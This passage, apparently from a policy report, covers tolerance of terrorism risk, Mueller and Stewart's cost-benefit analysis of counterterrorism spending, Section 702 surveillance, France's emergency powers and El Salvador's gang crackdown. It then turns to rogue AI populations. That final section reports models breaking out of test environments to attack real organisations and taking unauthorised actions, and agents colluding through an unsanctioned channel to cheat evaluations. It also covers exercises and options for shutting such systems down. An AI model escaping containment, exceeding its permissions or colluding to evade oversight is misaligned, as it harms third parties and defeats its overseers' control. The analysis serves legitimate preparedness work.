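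Party politics also mattered. A Labour government created CONTEST and Conservative governments kept it, so neither party can easily attack its aim. Kerry was in the last weeks of a campaign, and his opponents had no similar reason to hold back.

The danger was also much smaller than in Maudling's day. CONTEST counts 99 deaths from domestic attacks between January 2005 and July 2023. That is a little over five a year, which puts a person's annual chance of being killed at about one in 12 million, compared with about one in 3,200 in Northern Ireland in 1972.

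The timing of a remark may matter as much as these other factors. In September 2016 Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, called preparing for terrorist attacks "part and parcel" of living in a big city. Few people objected until the following March, when Donald Trump Jr. circulated the remark on the day of an attack in Westminster. Khan has since been re-elected twice. His case helps correct for people's tendency to remember Maudling, Kerry and Valls for the rows they caused and forget politicians who said similar things at quieter times.

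Governments also accept risk when they set budgets, though this attracts less attention. Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that threats from Russia and other states had forced it to "pare back" counterterrorism work, according to MCAC's *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024). The decision was temporary, and the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) promised £300 million more for counterterrorism policing. By then the official threat level was "severe", meaning an attack was highly likely within six months.

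### Mueller and Stewart's calculation

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have tried to work out how much security spending is worth its cost. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council found no adequate method for this at the Department of Homeland Security. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian research organisation, reported that the problem continued.

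One test in a paper for the Cato Institute is whether the risk is already low enough to accept. Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States in the 12 years after September 2001, which puts the annual chance of being killed at about one in 200 million. Starting the count in 2001, so that it includes the September 11 attacks, raises the chance to about one in 1.3 million. Britain's workplace safety regulator treats an annual risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable and one in 10,000 as the most the public should tolerate from industry. The annual risk in Northern Ireland in 1972 was well above that limit.

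A cost-benefit test also needs a price for the harm. Economists infer the value of a life saved from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $65 to remove a danger likely to kill one of them, they value that life at $6.5 million. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use a value of $6 million to $7 million, then add injuries, damaged property and lost business. Spending breaks even when

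n = C / (L × R)

Here C is its yearly cost, L is the loss from one successful attack, R is the share of the risk it removes, and n is the number of attacks that would succeed each year without any security measures.

They apply this to the growth in American domestic counterterrorism spending after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assume the extra spending removed half the risk, and that older measures and public vigilance removed another 45 percent. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 cost about $500 million, mostly because the hunt for the bombers shut down much of the city. So n is 75,000 / (500 × 0.5), or 300 such attacks a year.

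The table gives their results for other attacks and the same calculation for the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget, which they assume removes 90 percent of the risk.

| Attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion | Attacks needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year | 33 a year |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | About 7 a year |
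| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | About 7 a decade |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 300 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the $75 billion was too much, though they think the FBI's share could be justified. They are more critical of air marshals and body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work and, in their view, add almost no safety.

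These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) said the spending would need to stop 1,667 attacks a year of the kind that failed in Times Square in 2010. That figure matches a loss of $100 million per attack and a 45 percent cut in risk. By 2014 they put the loss per attack at around $500 million, which accounts for most of the drop from 1,667 to 300.

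For attacks the size of the Boston bombing, however, the conclusion holds under almost any adjustment. If all security measures together stop 95 percent of attacks, 300 attempts a year would still leave 15 successes. The United States had one in 12 years. At the same 95 percent rate, that implies fewer than two successful attacks a year without any security, and the extra spending would then have saved about $400 million a year.

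### Harm beyond deaths, and the largest attacks

Critics of such calculations often say that deaths are a poor measure of the harm terrorism does. CONTEST illustrates this with the five attacks in Britain in 2017, which killed 36 people. It puts their direct costs at up to £172 million and cites a RAND Europe estimate that the indirect loss to the economy could have reached £3.4 billion.

This is a good objection to comparing terrorism with car crashes by counting deaths, but a weaker one to Mueller and Stewart's method, which includes indirect losses. Deaths account for only about $20 billion of their $200 billion estimate of losses from the September 2001 attacks. Counting each terrorism death twice, as a study for the Department of Homeland Security recommended, would raise the total to $220 billion.

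They do leave out the wars that followed. If an attack on that scale led to another $3 trillion of war spending, the $75 billion would break even at one attack about every 21 years. Mueller and Stewart reply that the United States bought the extra security and fought the wars anyway. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) calls avoiding overreaction "by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure". That is sensible advice for a president, but a security agency cannot count on the president to follow it.

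Rare, very large attacks are a more serious difficulty because they can cause more harm than all the others combined. Ten attacks a year the size of the Boston Marathon bombing would cost $5 billion. A one percent yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in New York would add an expected loss of $50 billion a year. Even in Britain, two attacks caused 74 of the 99 deaths counted in CONTEST.

A quiet decade is also weak evidence about disasters this rare. Even if terrorists would otherwise carry out three attacks like September 2001 every four years, the rate needed to justify the $75 billion, security that stopped 95 percent of them would make the chance of seeing none in 12 years 64 percent. The quiet therefore refutes the argument that the spending is worthwhile because it prevents small attacks, but it is compatible with the argument that the spending prevents enormous ones.

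Mueller and Stewart answer by examining the 54 Islamist cases they found in the United States after September 2001. Some of the plotters dreamed of toppling buildings but had little ability to do it. Officials who hinted at larger secret plots gave the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest no examples when she asked. This makes three attempts on the scale of September 2001 every four years very hard to believe. It is weaker evidence against one attempt every 60 years, which would be enough to justify the FBI's budget. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated in 2013 that the chance of at least one attack that deadly anywhere in the world between 1968 and 2007 was 11 to 35 percent, which makes September 2001 unusual but not wildly improbable.

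Mueller and Stewart also want officials to be neutral about risk, which means spending no more to avoid one huge loss than to avoid many small ones with the same expected total. Homeowners who buy insurance reasonably spend more to avoid a huge loss, because some losses are too large to recover from. A government might reasonably spend extra to prevent a nuclear attack for the same reason, but this would justify guarding nuclear material, not installing body scanners.

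### What people will tolerate

Surveys seldom ask how many terrorist attacks a year people would accept, so researchers have to infer it from people's worries and priorities, which do not closely follow the danger. The political scientist Robert Goodin cites a 1978 survey in which 60 percent of Americans and 30 percent of Britons called terrorism a very serious threat. That year, terrorists killed 88 people in the United Kingdom and nobody in the United States. Familiarity may have made the British calmer, although most of them lived far from the violence in Northern Ireland.

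People accept little risk from terrorism only partly because they misjudge the odds. Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 dangers for a 2019 article in the American Journal of Political Science. They were quite accurate in ranking which dangers killed more people, with a correlation of 0.82 with the real figures. But their views on what the government should do depended more on how much they thought the victims deserved protection and whether they saw the problem as the government's job. In 2009, Kip Viscusi asked people to choose between safety policies and found that they valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster, and about as highly as preventing a road death. Telling people who think this way that terrorism kills fewer people than drowning will not change their minds.

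Attacks make people more worried about terrorism, but much of that worry can fade quickly. In Gallup polls, 58 percent of Americans worried just after the September 2001 attacks that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. The share fell to about 35 percent by early 2002, then passed 50 percent again in December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino.

People can lose patience with the government even when they have got used to the danger. After each of the two large attacks in France in 2015, more than half of Ifop poll respondents trusted the government to fight terrorism. After the 2016 attack in Nice, 33 percent did. CCME describes how the parties, which had mostly held back in 2015, began criticizing the government almost immediately after Nice, with a presidential election less than a year away.

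Mueller and Stewart think politicians exaggerate the political risk of responding to terrorism with restraint, because voters have often accepted it. Ronald Reagan withdrew American marines from Lebanon within months of a 1983 bombing that killed 241 servicemen, and won 49 states the next year. But those deaths were overseas, and Reagan did not tell the public that more were acceptable. Voters may be less willing to forgive a politician who says so than one who only responds with restraint.

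### Who bears the risk

Maudling was describing a level of violence that other people would have to live with. After March 1972, the ministers who set security policy in Northern Ireland answered to a parliament in London, where the province had 12 of 630 seats. Relying on local forces later shifted danger from soldiers who went home after a tour to recruits who lived among their enemies. IRA members had already killed two off-duty soldiers of the locally recruited Ulster Defence Regiment on 7 and 8 December 1971, one of them in his home.

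The imbalance persisted after Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement. Paul Nolan counted 158 killings in the following 20 years and wrote in The Irish Times that they drew little attention because most took place in poor neighbourhoods. Before 2023, Israel's border towns similarly took much of the rocket fire that the rest of the country found tolerable. Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff found in 2014 that right-wing parties gained two to six percentage points of the vote in Israeli towns that came within range of rockets from Gaza. People who bear more of the risk may therefore want a tougher policy, but voters outside the range can outnumber them in a national election.

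Exposure to terrorism does not always push voters that way. New York and Washington, the cities attacked in 2001, voted overwhelmingly for Kerry in 2004, as they do for almost any Democrat.

Politicians bear some of the risk they accept. The IRA nearly killed Margaret Thatcher in 1984, and attackers murdered the British MPs Jo Cox in 2016 and David Amess in 2021. But politicians can get protection that their constituents cannot. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Root-and-branch review of security for those in public life* announced more police support for public figures.

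## Surveillance, emergency powers and the case of El Salvador

People living under a managed-threat doctrine put up with some attacks and with the powers their government uses to prevent others. Governments often introduce such powers as temporary emergency measures. If they do not expect the threat to end, they have no obvious date for giving the powers up.

Politics also favours renewal. Legislators who let a surveillance law lapse may get the blame for the next attack, while those who renew it rarely hear from the people it harms, most of whom never learn that an agency read their messages. Supporters can cite a quiet year as evidence that the powers are working and an attack as evidence that the government needs more of them. If legislators review a power every two years and renew it nine times out of ten, it lasts 20 years on average.

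### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the program's rules each year but not the individual targets. When a target and an American exchange messages, the agencies obtain the American's messages too, and the FBI can search its share of the collected communications for an American's name without a warrant.

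The programme grew out of secret surveillance that President Bush ordered after September 2001. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2007 with a law meant to last 180 days, replaced that law with Section 702 in 2008, and renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal extended the programme to drug trafficking. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), the court refused the first application for this new use in February 2025 because the agencies' rules did not protect Americans' information explicitly enough. The court approved an amended version that April.

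| Year | Estimated foreign targets | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The FBI misused these searches for years. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the problem to about 2016, when government lawyers noticed that some FBI staff misunderstood the rule that a search must be likely to find foreign intelligence. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Court opinions released later describe searches for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests over George Floyd's murder, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

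The FBI then changed its computer systems so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and the 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for information about an American in advance. The inspector general found that widespread misuse had apparently stopped, but had only a year of data and would not predict that the improvement would last. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and was losing its independence within the bureau. Several officials also worried that staff now avoided searches they should make.

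Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it by 45 days in April, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), but could not agree on a longer renewal. The surveillance continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing court orders stay in force until they run out, and the court had approved another year of collection in March. Two senior senators had also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore the law before the new Congress met. Civil liberties groups wanted a warrant requirement first. By mid-November,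 according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defence bill.

### What reviewers found about the security benefit

The most recent public review, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), concludes that the United States is safer with the programme. Its evidence includes a planned ISIS-inspired attack on a concert in Europe, which foreign police stopped with the help of Section 702 information. It also reports that 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 drew on the programme.

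The briefing figure shows that analysts use the programme heavily, but not how much they would have missed without it. The concert case is better evidence, though outsiders cannot check what else the police knew. The board also lacked a quorum, so the review came from its staff and its one remaining member, Beth Williams. In 2023 Williams had dissented from the majority's recommendation to require court approval before searches for information about Americans.

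In 2014, however, the same board reviewed a separate programme that collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA) had stopped using a narrower replacement by 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020. Temporary powers can therefore end, at least when independent reviewers with access to classified information find that they achieve little.

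### France after November 2015

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, as attackers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. The emergency let officials order house searches and confine people to their homes without first asking a judge. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years.

By late 2016, French police had carried out about 4,300 searches under the state of emergency, leading to about 20 investigations into terrorist conspiracy. The police also found hundreds of weapons, and the searches may have unsettled networks they did not expose. But a parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2016 that the emergency had done little to improve security and that its effect had faded quickly. Officials also used emergency powers against people with no link to terrorism. Amnesty International counted 639 orders issued by May 2017 that barred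 named people from demonstrations, 574 of them during protests against a labour law.

A law passed in October 2017 put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law just before the emergency ended. Officials could still restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones, but they now needed a judge's approval to search a home. They searched only about 70 homes in the first year. The need for approval may have deterred weak requests, but searches had already become less frequent during the emergency. Most took place in its first few weeks, when the police already had a list of people they wanted to investigate. Parliament set the main powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

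### A test of chilled behaviour

Surveillance can also affect people no agency has targeted, if they avoid lawful reading or speech because they think they may be watched. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed several secret programmes, including collection under Section 702. In a 2016 article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the date of the revelations to look for a chilling effect.

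Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Views were rising until June 2013, then fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same sudden drop.

The Boston Marathon bombing had increased interest in terrorism in April 2013, so part of the fall in page views may have been a return to normal. The data also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, which more people were starting to use. The move to mobile could explain a slow decline, but it would not easily explain a sudden drop confined to sensitive subjects. Page views also cannot show who stopped reading or why. The study is reasonable evidence that news of surveillance put some readers off for a while, but weaker evidence of a lasting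 change.

### El Salvador's gang truce

El Salvador has tried both to manage its gangs and to eliminate them. The two largest, MS-13 and Barrio 18, began in Los Angeles and spread to El Salvador after the United States deported members in the 1990s. They made most of their money by extorting shops and bus companies, and they controlled who could enter many poor neighbourhoods.

In March 2012 El Salvador's government moved about 30 gang leaders from a maximum-security prison to prisons with looser rules, where they could pass orders to their members more easily. In return the leaders told their members to stop killing each other. A former guerrilla, Raúl Mijango, and a Catholic bishop, Fabio Colindres, mediated, and the government at first denied any part in the deal. Within weeks, killings fell from about 14 a day to five or six.

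The figures below are official and rounded before 2022.

| Year | Homicides | Per 100,000 people | Government policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4,400 | 70 | Ordinary policing |
| 2012 | 2,600 | 41 | Truce from March |
| 2013 | 2,500 | 40 | Truce weakening |
| 2014 | 3,900 | 62 | Truce collapsing |
| 2015 | 6,700 | 105 | Crackdown |
| 2016 | 5,300 | 81 | Crackdown |
| 2019 | 2,400 | 36 | Nayib Bukele president from June |
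| 2021 | 1,150 | 18 | Alleged secret bargaining |
| 2022 | 495 | 8 | State of exception from March |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 | State of exception |
| 2024 | 114 | 1.9 | State of exception |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 | State of exception |

The truce had little public support, partly because the gangs continued to extort people. In May 2013 the Supreme Court removed the security minister who had backed it, ruling that a military officer could not hold the post. His successor restricted the mediators. In January 2015 a new president refused to negotiate, and the government soon sent the gang leaders back to maximum security. That year was El Salvador's deadliest of the century.

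The rise in killings after the truce collapsed nearly cancelled out the lives it had saved. About 21,000 people died from 2012 to 2016, compared with 22,000 if the 2011 rate had continued. The crackdown probably contributed to the later deaths, but the truce had also given gangs a reason to threaten more killings by rewarding them for not killing. Officials in Boston had avoided this problem by offering gangs "a promise, not a deal".

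Homicides then fell for six years. In 2020 the Salvadoran news site El Faro reported that Bukele's officials were secretly negotiating with MS-13 in prison, and in 2021 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two of them. The Treasury alleged that the government had offered money and better prison conditions in return for political support and fewer killings. Bukele denied it. In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days, and El Faro later published recordings in which one of the officials appeared to link the killings to a broken agreement.

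### Mass imprisonment since 2022

El Salvador's legislature declared a state of exception on 27 March 2022. Police could then arrest people without telling them why and hold them for 15 days, instead of three, before they saw a judge. A later law allowed courts to try hundreds of people together, and in August 2025 the legislature gave prosecutors up to two more years to prepare many of the cases.

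Police had made more than 93,000 arrests by September 2026, equal to about 1.5 percent of the population, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Bukele said in late 2024 that the government had released 8,000 innocent people, roughly one in ten of those arrested by then. The number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since many prisoners have never had a trial.

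Even fairly careful police would make many mistakes in a campaign this large. Suppose a country of six million people has 60,000 gang members, and the police arrest 90 percent of them but also one in every 200 other people. They arrest 54,000 gang members and about 30,000 other people, so more than a third of those arrested are innocent.

The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario had counted 584 deaths in custody by early November 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Ingrid Escobar denuncia "deriva autoritaria" y aumento a 584 muertes en cárceles* (2026). Some of these prisoners would have died of illness anyway, so the total is not a count of killings. But when the human rights group Cristosal investigated 153 such deaths in 2023, it found signs of violence in dozens.

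### Whether elimination worked

The strongest evidence that the gangs collapsed comes from El Faro, a critic of the government. After visiting former gang strongholds, it reported in February 2023 that the gangs no longer controlled them and that extortion had largely stopped. Many residents could visit neighbouring districts for the first time in years. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad* (2026) reports 1,351 days without a homicide under Bukele, about half the time since he took office.

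The growth model may explain why this crackdown succeeded where milder ones had failed. Police arrested about 60,000 people in the first nine months, roughly the gangs' estimated membership. Even if only half of those arrested belonged to gangs, the gangs lost about half their members. That is a removal rate m of about 0.9 a year, well above the illustrative recruitment rate of 0.5, and a group that loses members so much faster than it recruits them shrinks towards zero.

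Official statistics exaggerate the success somewhat. They leave out deaths in custody, people whom the police say they killed in clashes, and some bodies from unmarked graves. But even if the true number of homicides in 2025 was double the official count, the rate would be under three per 100,000.

A more serious doubt is whether the mass arrests caused the fall in homicides. The homicide rate had already fallen from 105 to 18 per 100,000 people before the arrests began, possibly with the help of secret bargaining with the gangs. The arrests can explain only the later fall, but they are the best explanation for the end of gang control over neighbourhoods.

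The result may not last if the government starts releasing large numbers of prisoners. El Salvador's earlier crackdowns, which began in 2003, put gang members together in prisons, where their leaders built stronger national organisations. Today's prisons are much stricter, but thousands of young men who were not in a gang have now spent years sharing cells with gang members, and many will find it hard to get work after release.

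Other countries would struggle to copy the policy. El Salvador is small, and its gangs were easy to find because they held fixed territories and many older members had tattoos. The gangs were also poor. In 2016 El Faro and the New York Times estimated that MS-13 earned about $31 million a year, or $15 a week for each member. A Mexican cartel can buy heavy weapons and bribe generals. In Ecuador, where gangs profit from the cocaine trade, the president declared an internal armed conflict in January 2024 and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Homicides fell that year but reached a record of more than 9,000 in 2025.

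### Comparing the two kinds of cost

Managing a threat spreads a smaller burden over an unlimited time. Elimination concentrates a heavy burden in a few years, in the hope that it will then end. Suppose management costs c a year, while elimination costs E at the start and u a year afterwards to prevent the threat from returning. Elimination becomes cheaper after

T = E / (c − u)

years, provided u is less than c. If c is 2 and E is 20, elimination pays off after ten years if it needs no upkeep. With upkeep of 1.5 a year, that takes 40 years, and if the upkeep is 2 or more, it never does.

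El Salvador's crackdown is a heavy burden to maintain because the state of exception is still in force and most of those detained are still in prison. Detention can easily outlast its original purpose, as it did for ISIS families in Syria. If the government needs emergency powers indefinitely to keep the gangs from returning, the crackdown imposes a continuing burden on top of a heavy initial one.

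The benefits are also large. El Salvador recorded 845 homicides from 2022 to 2025, about 3,750 fewer than if the 2021 rate had continued. That reduction is more than six times the number of known deaths in custody, though homicides might have kept falling without the arrests. Someone who counts only lives saved and lost would probably favor the policy. It looks much worse to someone who also counts the years that innocent people have spent in prison, or who thinks a government has no right to imprison them to protect others.

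The two approaches also harm different people. Section 702 exposes a great many people to a small loss of privacy, and most of them are foreigners who cannot vote in the United States. In El Salvador, the worst harm falls on young men from poor neighbourhoods and their families, many of whom had also suffered most from the gangs.

### Safeguards and how they have fared

Expiry dates are the most common safeguard. They worked fairly well for Section 702. The government needed votes to renew it and legislators wanted something in return, so the 2018 and 2024 renewals both added limits on searches. France's expiry date only postponed the decision to make the powers permanent.

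El Salvador's emergency powers have the shortest time limits, and these limits have made the least difference. The state of exception lasts about 30 days at a time, and the legislature has extended it 57 times, most recently to 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). If each vote had had a 5 percent chance of ending the state of exception, it would have had only about a 5 percent chance of lasting this long. Bukele's party dominates the legislature, and the previous extension passed with 57 of 60 votes. In Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026), the vice-president says the measure will end when the people want it to. An expiry date restrains a government only if the legislature might refuse to renew its powers, so a vote every two years after a public review may be a stronger restraint than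 a routine monthly vote.

Independent review has a better record, but governments can weaken it. American auditors and judges uncovered the FBI's misuse and forced changes. Yet the privacy board has no quorum. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General also reported that the FBI had dropped a plan to let non-lawyer supervisors approve some searches for Americans but might revive it. In El Salvador, Bukele's allies in the legislature replaced the top constitutional judges and the attorney general in 2021, before the mass arrests began. Cristosal moved its staff abroad in 2025 after police arrested one of its leading lawyers.

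Deletion rules limit how long agencies can keep the data they collect. The NSA generally has to delete unreviewed Section 702 data after five years. In 2017, after breaking the rules on searches, it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target and deleted most of those it had obtained that way. Congress banned this type of collection in 2024. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2016 that police could not copy data from computers during emergency searches without better safeguards. Parliament restored the power five months later, but required a judge's approval and the deletion of most of the data within three months.

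Deleting data cannot undo an arrest or withdraw a report that officials have already used. Detention is also harder to reverse than data collection. Many of the prisoners El Salvador has released still face charges, so the police can arrest them again.

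## Proposed responses to a rogue AI population

The adversaries described so far were all groups of people, though some, like TrickBot's operators, worked through machines. A rogue AI population would consist of AI systems that copy and support themselves, with nobody in charge. No such population was known to exist as of October 2026, but a few researchers had begun planning for one, and that summer's incidents made the planning more urgent.

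### What it would need

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, along with software that uses them to produce text, code or commands. Copying the file is easy, but a copy does nothing until it runs on a computer. Each running copy of the most capable models needs several specialised chips, usually in a data centre, so the number of working copies depends on how much hardware the population can rent or steal.

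The chips need electricity, and both cost money. Suppose each copy needs eight chips, each of which draws a kilowatt and rents for $2 an hour. A thousand copies would then use eight megawatts, enough for more than 6,000 American homes, and cost about $140 million a year. The population could avoid the bill by breaking into other people's computers, but the owners might notice. The population would also need network access to reach new machines, receive money and coordinate its copies.

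*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds robots and factories to the list of things an AI would need to operate worldwide, though an AI could survive locally with less. A hidden AI population could probably do without robots as long as people kept repairing the data centres for their own reasons.

A population might begin with a model that leaves its developer's computers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, describes a system that arranges to run on another company's hardware, where its developer can't switch it off, in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. A population might also begin with a hacking agent that a government or criminal gang deploys and then loses control of. Early agents of this kind probably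 wouldn't last, because they would have to support themselves, keep to their own objectives and resist everyone trying to shut them down. But defenders might not notice when agents became able to do all this.

### The incidents of 2026

Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of environments meant to contain them. Full escape, which a rogue population would require, was still hypothetical.

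The best-documented cases involve Claude, a family of models made by the American company Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations.

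In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had also tried and failed to find money to pay for a phone number. Another model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns started from points in the same exercise.

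None of these incidents involved a self-sustaining population. According to the assessment Anthropic published in September, each run involved a single copy of Claude, which worked for 10 to 34 hours and never tried to coordinate with other agents. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It had first blamed the incidents mainly on operational failures, but now concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found that one kind of monitoring would have missed the most serious incident. A search of 481 million transcripts, limited to the company's own records, found no other case as serious.

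Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took actions they had not authorised.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, came closer to being a population in one respect, because many of them worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reported that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on tests and that 700 of them joined the attack. Sourbut uses this incident as a running example but does not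 count it as a full escape.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents had done what their training rewarded, in tests with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. Misra and Guerrero-Saade have a good case that these agents had no agenda of their own, but a system without one could still become dangerous if it found that obtaining more computers helped with its assigned task.

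### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND researchers held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on an imagined outbreak of rogue AI. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

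In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents have not communicated, and their motives are unknown.

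Participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so participants wanted a much faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

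They found that they lacked most of what they needed for the second half:

- They had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system, and most of the experts who could do it worked for private companies.
- They did not know which machines to shut down first, or whether the government could shut them down without shutting down everything.
- They wanted backups for essential services, and one group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phones and networks they would use to organise a response.
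- They had no prepared channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency.
- They had no overall plan.

Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared the public would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

By the second half of the exercise, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, partly because the scenario had the agents spread worldwide before anyone identified them. The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared the government was than of how an outbreak would go.

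### Attacking it everywhere at once

Every group wanted to strike back at the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer (2025), who also helped write the report on the exercise, examined the extreme end of that range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. It covers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

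| Option | Aim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Elimination, or severe degradation | Uncertain effect, enormous harm to people, risk of nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Containment | Too many alternative routes |
| "Digital vermin", programs that spread and use up computing power | Degradation | The rogue AI might defeat them |
| "Hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes copies | Elimination | It must be strong enough to win and still obey people |

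A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Even then the chips might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold. The explosions could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war.

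Shutting down the internet would also be hard. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its central servers, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder to bypass. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private networks. A shutdown would at best slow the AI's spread and coordination. People would still have to remove it from infected machines, and organise that work without the internet.

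Vermeer thought specialised AI was more likely to work than other responses, though still highly speculative. A hunter/killer system could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But the restrictions that kept the system under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it could become a second rogue AI.

Vermeer concluded that none of the options was likely to be reliable against a population that had already spread around the world. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and noted that these would probably be better if officials knew which sites to target.

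### Containing it first, then removing it

Gruetzemacher's plan starts with local measures and escalates. It divides responses to an AI that is resisting control into three classes:

- **Class 0** stays within a single facility. It includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.
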